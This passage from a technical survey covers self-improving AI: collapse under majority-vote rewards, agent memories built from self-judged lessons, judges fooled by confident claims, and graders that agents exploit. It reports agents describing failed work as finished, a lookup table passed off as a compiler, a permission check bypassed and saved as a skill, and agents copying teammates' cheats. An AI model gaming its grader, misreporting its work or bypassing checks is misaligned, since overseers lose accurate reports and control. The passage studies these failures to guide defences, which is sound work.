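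Shafayat and colleagues point out that this outcome is optimal under the reward. If the learner gives answer x to a question with probability p(x), its expected reward with many samples is approximately the largest p(x), which is 1 when the learner always gives the same answer. A model that solves every problem would earn this maximum, but so would a model that answers every question with the same number. The second may be much easier to learn on hard problems because it requires no mathematics.

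*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed to answering "1" to almost every question. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose true answer was 1. The errors no longer cancelled out because every question pushed the model towards the same answer. The paper's remedy blocks updates to the final answer's tokens, so that the reward acts only on the reasoning before them.

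### Stopping early and fixing the labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and kept the version of the model that scored best on them. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the small set was enough to find a good stopping point. Measuring the chosen model's final accuracy fairly requires different problems, because these were used to choose it.

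The researchers also tried taking all the votes once, from the starting model, and storing the results as permanent labels. A constant answer then earns a reward only where it matches a stored label. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary voting. The stored labels include the starting model's mistakes, but training can't add new mistakes to them.

Choosing easier problems also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model only on the third of DAPO problems where the starting model's majority was largest, it improved over three passes without collapsing and did about as well as a model trained on true answers for all of DAPO. They got similar results when they used true answers to pick the easiest third, which suggests that majority size was a usable guide to difficulty.

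Training on a small set of problems can also prevent collapse. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of the DAPO dataset. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that the model memorises its answers to a few problems without changing much else. In one test, they chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to these problems, but its accuracy on two other benchmarks improved.

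### How the reward and the starting model affect collapse

He et al. tuned the settings for each of five rewards separately, but nearly every run still declined eventually, in ways that differed by reward. With the most stable settings they found for the voting reward, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
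| Probability of the whole text | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability, negative entropy | The model repeated itself |

The formulas explain the last two rows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token text has a probability of 35% and a 100-token text 0.003%, so the first formula strongly favours short answers. Averaging removes that advantage, but a repeated phrase is easy to predict, so every extra repetition raises the average.

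Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also found majority voting more robust than an entropy reward. They tested both on five models and six benchmarks, using the final version of each model rather than the best one from during training. The entropy reward collapsed in 11 of the 30 model-benchmark combinations and the majority vote in 3.

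Whether training fails also depends on the starting model. He et al. tracked reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what the true answers would have given. With voting on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with further supervised training.

This difference can be useful for choosing a model. He and colleagues recorded the step at which reward accuracy fell below 1% for seven models. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from later training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training in full. The test still needs true answers to measure reward accuracy, even though voting does not. The correlation is suggestive at best, since it rests on only seven models from three families.

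### When correct answers disappear

Rising overall accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through majority-vote training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of problems were solvable from the start and remained so. The models lost accuracy on 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

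The losses were concentrated in weaker models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on 53.8% of problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, but Llama's overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Some of its losses must have been partial, because it could have scored at most 46.2% if it could no longer solve any of those problems. Wang and colleagues used a modified voting method on the same model and benchmark, and found that the model still solved about 90% of the problems its majority answer had got right at the start. The damage therefore seems to depend on the method and on what counts as a loss.

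Lin and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the period in which right answers can still win the vote. Among the MATH-500 problems on which Llama eventually lost accuracy or always failed, the right answer won close to 58% of votes early on and almost none by the final third of training. As in the two-round example, once a wrong answer leads, each update makes it harder for the right one to recover.

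The researchers propose the flip rate as a warning sign that can be measured without the true answers. It is the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate rose while answers were competing and fell before accuracy visibly dropped. But it also falls when the vote settles on the right answer, so a low flip rate alone does not show that anything is wrong.

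Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate to decide how to train on each problem. While the winning answer keeps changing, it reduces the reward and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested vote has settled, the method skips some updates on that problem. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 42.3% with plain voting to 45.5%. For Llama, the share of problems that lost accuracy fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

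### Why more votes can't correct a wrong majority

Wang and colleagues separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose the vote because of an unlucky sample. Sampling more answers fixes only the second problem.

Their analysis covers questions with two possible answers. If the learner gives the right one with probability a, and m is the number of votes, the chance that the sample's winner differs from the answer the model prefers is at most

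exp(−2m(a − 1/2)²).

This shrinks quickly as m grows. With a = 0.6, a vote picks the right answer 60% of the time with one sample, 79% with 15 and about 95% with 63. With a = 0.4, it does so 40%, 21% and about 5% of the time. More votes make the label more stable, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, they also make the label more likely to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues also show this kind of error affecting a whole run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. Almost all of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The average share of samples that agreed with the winning answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. All four methods they compared, including their own, collapsed with this model and dataset. Using a small set of questions therefore does not guarantee stability when the starting model can solve almost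 none of them.

Their own method makes smaller updates when the vote is close, because another sample is more likely to change the result. It matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of the 30 combinations. It can't detect when a large majority is wrong, which Wang and colleagues say is generally impossible without outside information. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers many refinements of voting and likewise concludes that consensus provides "no independent guarantee of correctness".

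### Measuring the bias and pooling several models

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, gives three measures of what goes wrong in these rewards. Let r be the reward a solution receives, r\* the reward it would receive from the true answer, and r̃ the reward it would receive from its own model's vote alone.

- Reward noise is the average of |r − r\*|.
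- Self-feedback bias is 1 minus the average of |r − r̃|. It equals 1 when the learner's own vote fully determines the reward.
- Symmetry bias is U/O − a/(1 − a), where U is the average reward withheld from right answers, O is the average undeserved reward given to wrong ones, and a is accuracy. If errors hit right and wrong answers at the same rate, it is zero. A negative value means that too much of the error is undeserved reward.

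In the example with a wrong leader, 40% of solutions earn a reward they don't deserve and 30% are denied one they do, so reward noise is 0.70. After two rounds it rises to 0.92. If a batch contains that question and its mirror image, where the right answer leads, the batch's symmetry bias falls from +0.21 to −0.74 in two rounds. This happens because few correct solutions to the first question remain to be denied a reward, while nearly all of its wrong solutions earn full reward.

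Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic and corrupted the true rewards to vary each of the three biases separately. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Stronger self-feedback amplified good updates when the majority was right and bad ones when it was wrong.

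Their remedy, RLER, trains several models together and pools their answers into one vote, so that no single model sets its own reward. It also blends the all-or-nothing reward with a softer one that equals an answer's share of the pooled vote, and gives the softer reward more weight when the models are unsure. In the example, a purely soft reward would cut the noise from 0.70 to 0.46 if the remaining 30% of solutions shared one answer. The most common answer, which is wrong, would still earn the highest reward, so softening the reward slows the error but doesn't reverse it.

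RLER also limits how many solutions from an uncertain majority enter the training data, and merges the models into one at the end. It did 6.2% better than the best method using a single model's own rewards, and came within 3.6% of training on true answers. As with a panel of judges, pooling helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### Checking votes with a tool

A computer program can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how popular an answer is. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second language model turn each solution into a short Python program and run it. If the program's output matched the solution's answer, that solution's vote counted five times.

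Suppose four of ten solutions give the same wrong answer, three give the right answer and three give other answers. A solution that passes the check counts as five votes instead of one. If only one solution passes, and it is correct, the right answer wins with 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 votes to 4. If one of the four solutions with the shared wrong answer also passes, that answer keeps its lead with 8 votes to 7. The check can only add votes to answers that the learner has already produced.

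Tool-checked voting beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark tested. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, accuracy was 7.7% before training, 15.8% after plain voting and 20.8% after tool-checked voting. It was 18.3% with a checking model but no program to run, so the model and the program both contributed. Some of the gain may come from adding a second model, since accuracy reached only 16.7% when the learner wrote its own checking programs. However, two other learners kept most of their gains in that setup.

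The checker was right about only 73% of the solutions, so Liao and colleagues gave passing solutions extra votes instead of discarding the rest. Discarding them was less reliable because it removed correct solutions whose checks had failed.

The largest difference appeared on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. Voting with a logic solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true, raised accuracy to 78.5%. These puzzles translate easily into formal statements. A weak checking model can remove the benefit. When the checking model had 0.5 billion parameters and could barely write code, the pseudo-labels were less stable than those from a plain vote.

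## Storing lessons from attempts the agent has judged itself

An agent can also improve without changing its weights, by writing notes about past attempts and reading them before new ones. The notes may be short lessons, step-by-step routines, pieces of code or whole recordings of earlier attempts. When the agent misjudges an attempt, a specific false statement ends up in its memory. An operator can find and delete that statement, which is impossible with an error spread over billions of weights. Until then, the agent may read the statement whenever a similar task comes up.

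### How a verdict becomes a lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built such a memory for agents that use websites and repair software. Each task goes through five steps:

1. The harness finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the new task.
3. The same language model reads the request, the actions, the final page and the agent's reply, and labels the attempt a success or a failure.
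4. The model writes up to three lessons. After a success it explains why the attempt worked, and after a failure it explains what went wrong and how to prevent it.
5. The harness stores the lessons with the recorded attempt. It never removes old ones.

The verdict from step 3 decides which question the model answers in step 4. In one test task, the goal was to find the date of a customer's first purchase in a web shop. An agent without memory looked only at the list of recent orders and gave the wrong date. If a judge had accepted that answer, the model would have had to explain why the attempt succeeded, and might have stored the advice to look under recent orders. Later attempts receive only a lesson's title and text, so nothing in the agent's instructions would reveal the mistake. If the agent followed the advice and the judge erred again, the memory would gain a second lesson supporting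 the first.

Even so, the method worked well on WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on copies of shops, forums and other sites. The table compares it with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier system that stores routines only from attempts labeled as successful. WebArena's own rules determined which tasks succeeded, so the measured gains do not depend on the judge's labels.

| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
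|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

On the shopping tasks, the judge's verdicts matched the true labels only 72.7% of the time. To test the effect of these errors, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge's verdicts with true labels and reversed a fixed share of them at random. The agent's success rate was similar at label accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest with unaltered true labels. One likely reason the errors had little effect in that range is that lessons are only advice, and the agent is instructed to consider whether each one is relevant.

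However, random reversals are the mildest kind of error. In the robot experiments by Guan and colleagues, a judge's mistakes did far less harm after the researchers shuffled them. We can therefore learn little from the simulation about a judge that makes the same mistake on every similar task. As with any grader, more of the stored successes would also be false on harder tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on only 13.8% of tasks that span several websites. If the judge mislabeled 27.3% of the successes and 27.3% of the failures, about 70% of the successes stored from those tasks would be false.

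Reading more lessons does not make up for the bad ones. The agent succeeded on 49.7% of the shopping tasks when it read lessons from one earlier task, and on 44.4% when it read lessons from four.

### How accurately models judge agents' work

Other judges of that period made similar mistakes. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 attempts at web tasks and compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with those labels. No judge's precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, was above 70%. The design that ReasoningBank's judge follows reached 68%. The benchmarks' own rules reached 84% but accepted only 56% of the real successes. One rule required the name Acadia National Park alone and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

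Several of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of its own work. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row and wrote that this was the right product, and the judge agreed. Another had to buy a box of cereal and stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge marked the cereal as bought.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced WebJudge, a more careful judge for the benchmark Online-Mind2Web. WebJudge lists the task's main requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and reads them alongside the agent's actions. Its verdicts agreed with people's on 83.6% to 87.0% of attempts, depending on which model it used.

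Agreement was lower on another agent's attempts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared WebJudge with an older judge, WebVoyager, and with the paper's own Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it sees the attempt, picks screenshots for each criterion, and relies on the screenshots when they contradict the agent's claims. The table covers 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts that outside annotators had labeled. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

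| Judge and model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 78% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 64% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 71% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 66% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 39% |

Only about one attempt in six succeeded, so even with a false positive rate of 8%, more than a third of the attempts a memory stored as successes would be failures. A newer model made the two older judges stricter, but they also rejected more real successes. Rosset and colleagues' verifier accepted just 1% of failures on the 140 attempts used to develop it, so the second set is the fairer test. People also miss failures. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

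A judge can estimate an overall success rate well and still be a poor source of lessons. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge modelled on WebJudge agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts. Its estimate of the success rate was off by only 4.7 percentage points because 7 false acceptances partly cancelled 14 false rejections. These errors don't cancel when an agent stores lessons from individual attempts, so each of the 21 mistakes can produce a wrong lesson.

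Some evidence of whether a task succeeded never appears on the screen. A screenshot of a terminal, for instance, shows only the last few lines of output. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two graders on 120 tasks in desktop software. A language-model judge matched the human verdict on 95 tasks, and a program that inspected the application's final state matched it on 113.

### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

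Judges tend to believe the agent, so how often agents admit failure matters. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark compared the final database with the required result, so a refund counted only if it appeared in that database. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended with a claim that the work was done, 44% ended with an admission or a handover to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani classified the closing messages using text patterns, which agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

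The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that a second party who can check results makes agents' reports more accurate, although one domain with 15 such cases isn't enough to rule out other explanations.

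Advani then tested whether five language-model judges could distinguish these false successes from real ones. This is harder than judging all attempts, because it leaves out the failures that agents admit. The best combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The judges rated attempts with confident closing language as more complete, whether or not they had succeeded. A memory built on such verdicts would store the failures the agent admitted as warnings, but many of the failures it confidently reported as successes would be stored as examples to follow.

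A simple classifier trained on word patterns did better. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of attempts, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, and it needed labeled attempts from the same kind of task, so it is more useful for choosing what a person should check than for deciding what to store. Style also affected both the classifier and the judges. When Advani rewrote honest admissions as confident claims, roughly a fifth to a quarter of their verdicts changed.

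### When a recorded success teaches a bad shortcut

An agent can judge an attempt correctly and still store a bad lesson if the recorded outcome leaves out something that matters. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) counted customer-service successes again after excluding attempts that broke procedure, for instance by skipping a required policy check. On retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% and Mistral's from 68% to 16%. An agent that recorded only the outcome would store every excluded attempt as a good example.

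Gong and colleagues describe how an agent can reuse a shortcut outside its original context. A coding agent gets past a permission check to complete a repair, receives a high score and saves the method as a general skill. It then uses the skill in later tasks without retrieving the details of the original situation, which may have been the only one where the method was acceptable.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would follow such records. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had been rated highly, against the interests of the user or the business. No model did this without the histories. In one medical case, the agent suggested deep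 breathing to a person who had been shot, because reassurance had been rated highly in the past.

The researchers wrote these histories to be tempting, so the experiment measures how easily a bad memory misleads an agent, not how often such memories form. A longer simulation showed one way they can form. A customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its behaviour on the test requests had abruptly become much less safe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) ran a similar test on 11 models and also found that unsafe behaviour rose sharply once the models had a memory.

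The effect of a memory also depends on the model that reads it. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 41 cases of this kind, each with three recorded successes and three failures. They tested models before and after self-training on coding or maths tasks, and again after self-training in which a separate language model reviewed the tasks, reasoning and results. The table shows the share of cases in which each model avoided the shortcut.

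| Starting model | Before self-training | After | After, with outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 54% | 59% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 29% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 34% | 73% |

Each case is worth 2.4 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little, but the larger falls are harder to dismiss. On the finance cases, Qwen3-8B went from resisting all ten shortcuts to only four, and with outside review it again resisted all ten. The memories were identical throughout, so only the change in weights can explain the difference. An operator who replaces or retrains the model should test it again with the existing memory.

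### What to keep and when to recheck it

The most useful precaution is to store each verdict with the recorded attempt, the final state of the website or program, and the grader's name and version. ReasoningBank already keeps the recording, so a better judge could grade it later. On WebArena, judging an attempt used about 2,200 tokens and making it used about 49,300, so regrading an old attempt takes around 4% as many tokens as making a new one. Storing the evidence takes few resources, but showing it to the agent would lengthen every prompt.

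Lessons from failures need a separate label, because they propose remedies that nobody has tried. They are still worth keeping, since they raised ReasoningBank's success on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. The harness can mark them as untested until an attempt that follows the advice passes an independent check. MemTX, a system that Gong and colleagues discuss, similarly separates writing a memory from accepting it as true. This requires extra bookkeeping, and the agent will use some good advice too cautiously. Labels alone are also weak protection. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories only as references, the rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8% but was still 51.4%.

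When the grader changes, lessons based on the old grader's verdicts should count as untested until the new grader has judged the recorded attempts. Deleting everything the new grader rejects could destroy much of the memory. For example, WebJudge with GPT-5.2 rejected 57% of the real successes in the verifier's development set.

Two judges can help select attempts for human review, though the workload may be heavy. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 attempts. People reviewed all 74, along with 30 on which the models agreed. Reviewing attempts on which the judges agree matters because both can make the same error.

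The operator should also repeat a random sample of the stored successes and inspect the real result, such as whether the order exists in the shop's database. Each repeat takes a full attempt plus the inspection, but a small sample can expose a serious problem. If 30% of the stored successes are false and fail when repeated, a sample of ten will reveal at least one 97% of the time. The harness should also record which lessons each attempt used, so that when a lesson proves false, the operator can find later lessons based on it.

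## Grading with tests, answer checkers and proofs

Confident wording misled many of the judges in the previous sections. It does not affect a program that compares an answer with a key, or runs the attempt and measures the result. But the program's verdict covers only what it checks, and a learner trained on that verdict may learn only to pass those checks. The table orders five automated graders roughly by how much of an attempt they examine.

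| Grader | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known answer | The final answer equals the key | Whether the reasoning is sound and the key is right |
| Model comparing an answer with a reference | The model judged the two equivalent | Whether they are, or whether the response contains an answer at all |
| Unit tests | The program gave the expected output on the tested inputs | Every other input, and any requirement without a test |
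| Benchmark score | The result did better under the benchmark's conditions | Whether it does better in real use |
| Formal proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the theorem expresses what people meant |

### Matching a known answer

Exact matching rarely accepts a wrong answer. The rule-based maths checker in the first section accepted none, although it rejected about a tenth of the right ones. However, a match doesn't show how the learner reached the answer. Suppose a learner can solve 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It guesses correctly on a quarter of those, so 40% of its solutions pass, and half of the passing solutions contain reasoning that doesn't support the answer. Training then rewards that reasoning too. Questions with a wide range of possible answers reduce the problem because lucky guesses become rare.

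### Comparing an answer with a reference

Many correct answers can't be checked by matching text, so developers often give a language model the question, a reference answer and the learner's response, and ask whether the two answers agree. Such a checker can still be fooled, even though this task should be much easier than judging without a reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the learner stopped solving problems and wrote generic opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, which the checker, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted as correct.

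The researchers then tried ten content-free responses, including single punctuation marks, on a range of checkers. On questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 66% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%, while o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. These models are now old, but the spread is a good reason to test any new checker with content-free responses before training against it. Removing the question from the checker's instructions helped substantially, while having the checker reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help.

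Retraining the checker also worked. The researchers took 160,000 labelled responses and added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all marked as wrong. On a set of general questions, a checker trained without the additions accepted a blank response 11.5% of the time. The same base model trained with them accepted it 0.1% of the time and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. A larger retrained checker still accepted the blank response 3.9% of the time. The researchers measured these rates on a fixed list of responses, and a model trained against the checker may find other responses that it wrongly accepts.

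### Passing the visible tests

Agents now write more code than people can review, so a developer may know little about a program except that it passes its unit tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much those tests can miss, using two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks. The tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

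The agent receives a written specification and the visible tests, which mostly exercise one feature each. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The hidden tests combine features, for instance by joining two tables and then grouping the result. According to the researchers, they require nothing that the specification doesn't already imply, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is the gap:

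gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

In about 2,000 runs, agents built on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, for example, scored an average of 43 to 48 points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones, depending on how the harness searched for solutions. The gap was larger for weaker models than for stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same.

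The largest gaps occurred on large programs. No gap exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but some reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size predicts the gap only loosely, though, because some small programs have parts that interact in complicated ways and some large ones divide neatly into separate parts.

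Four programs show how different the causes can be.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table submitted as a C compiler | 97% | 0% |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The agent built the lookup table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the outputs in 2,900 lines of code. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. The same run had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the harness selected by score on the visible tests and chose the table. The agent exploited the grader, and the selection rule contributed as much to the outcome as the agent did.

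The database had a bug rather than a trick. Each handler worked correctly on its own, but the code that grouped rows could not find columns that came from a join. Claude's C Compiler handled all of the more than 900 valid programs in the standard suite that its developer had tested it against. But the hidden tests also included invalid programs, such as one that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters, and the compiler accepted many of them.

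The gap measures how far the visible tests overstate success, whatever the reason. Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking, but on inspection they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not mean the program is good.

More thorough visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The problem therefore comes partly from missing tests and partly from the difficulty of building a large working program. A developer should keep some tests hidden even after improving the visible ones.

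### Beating a benchmark score

When the goal is a faster or better program, the grader returns a score instead of a pass or fail. An earlier version of the SpecBench study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, measured how often a higher visible score came without a real improvement. One part covered 43 kernels, small programs that each do one calculation on a graphics processor. The agents saw how fast a kernel ran alone, while the hidden measure was how fast a whole model trained using it. The other part covered ten algorithm problems, with a few visible test cases and a larger hidden set.

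The visible score improved but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of kernel optimisations and 46.8% of algorithm optimisations. Longer searches widened the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

Some of these cases may not involve a flawed kernel. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%, which measurement noise can hide. The figures are best read as the share of visible improvements that a developer could not have used, which is still a serious problem for someone deciding what to adopt.

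Asking the agents to review their own work for exploitation after each new best score reduced the exploitation rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithms.

Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, found programs exploiting the graders in their own research. The user writes a function that scores each candidate program, and the system cannot edit that function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One user reported that a candidate had defined its own type of list and changed the meaning of its length. A scoring function that reads the length of such a list gets whatever number the candidate's code returns, so protecting the function's code is not enough. A harness can close this loophole by converting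 the output to plain numbers before scoring it.

Another participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". A language model checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started and caught many common ones, but others appeared during the search. Participants therefore ran short trials, examined pictures of the results and revised the score before starting a run of several days. They also added second measures, such as a count of broken constraints. Bäuerle and colleagues relied on interviews and messages, so they don't report how often loopholes were exploited. The same participants found new results and published several papers, so a score with loopholes can still be useful when an expert examines the highest-scoring results.

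### A self-improving agent that exploited less

Exploitation does not always grow as an agent improves itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent improves code for a task, guided by a score it can see. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The harness keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions score higher on data hidden from the inner agent.

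Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the harness accepted seven. The outer agent could see the hidden grades, so they were no longer an independent check on the final agent. The researchers therefore tested the final agent on four other benchmarks, where it matched or beat an agent their company had developed over two years.

They also measured exploitation on kernels, which the loop had not used for selection. They counted an agent as exploiting the score if its kernel ran more than 2% faster on its own but crashed in a real training run or kept less than half of that speedup. They checked 38 combinations of a kernel and a model that used it.

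| Agent | Combinations in which it exploited the score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After five accepted rewrites | 39% |
| After all seven | 32% |
| The company's own agent | 39% |

The rate fell from 55% to 32%, or from 21 combinations to 12. If the combinations were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 2 to 45 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The final agent's lead over the company's own is only three combinations, which could easily be chance. These rates are not comparable with the 73.8% from the earlier study, which used different models, longer searches and another definition of exploitation.

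Srikanth and colleagues state that the results don't identify which rewrites caused the fall. Nobody tested this by removing the changes one at a time. One possible cause is a statement, added to every request for code, that a hidden test would decide the final score. Another addition, a rule against choosing solutions with lucky high scores, can't have improved the agent's choices, because replaying it on the benchmark runs never changed which solution the agent picked.

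The study also doesn't establish that selecting on hidden data was the cause, since it had no matching run that selected on visible scores. There is some indirect evidence that it was. About a quarter of the graded rewrites the harness rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible score, so selecting on that score would have favoured different agents. The exploitation figures come from one lineage, and another run might not repeat them.

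### How often current agents cheat

The latest models differ greatly in how often they take such shortcuts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

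| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating broadly, to include interfering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing a model's developer is a poor substitute for testing the model itself. A low rate in these tests also doesn't guarantee a low rate after further training against a weak grader.

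Whether agents cheat depends on the setting as well as the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

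Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

Self-improving agents often read their own past attempts, so these results affect what a harness should show them. Lessons from ordinary failures can help an agent, as the previous section described, but a record of a working exploit contains instructions for repeating it. It is safer to remove the exploit from the shared record and keep a copy that only the operator can read.

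### Tests the learner writes itself

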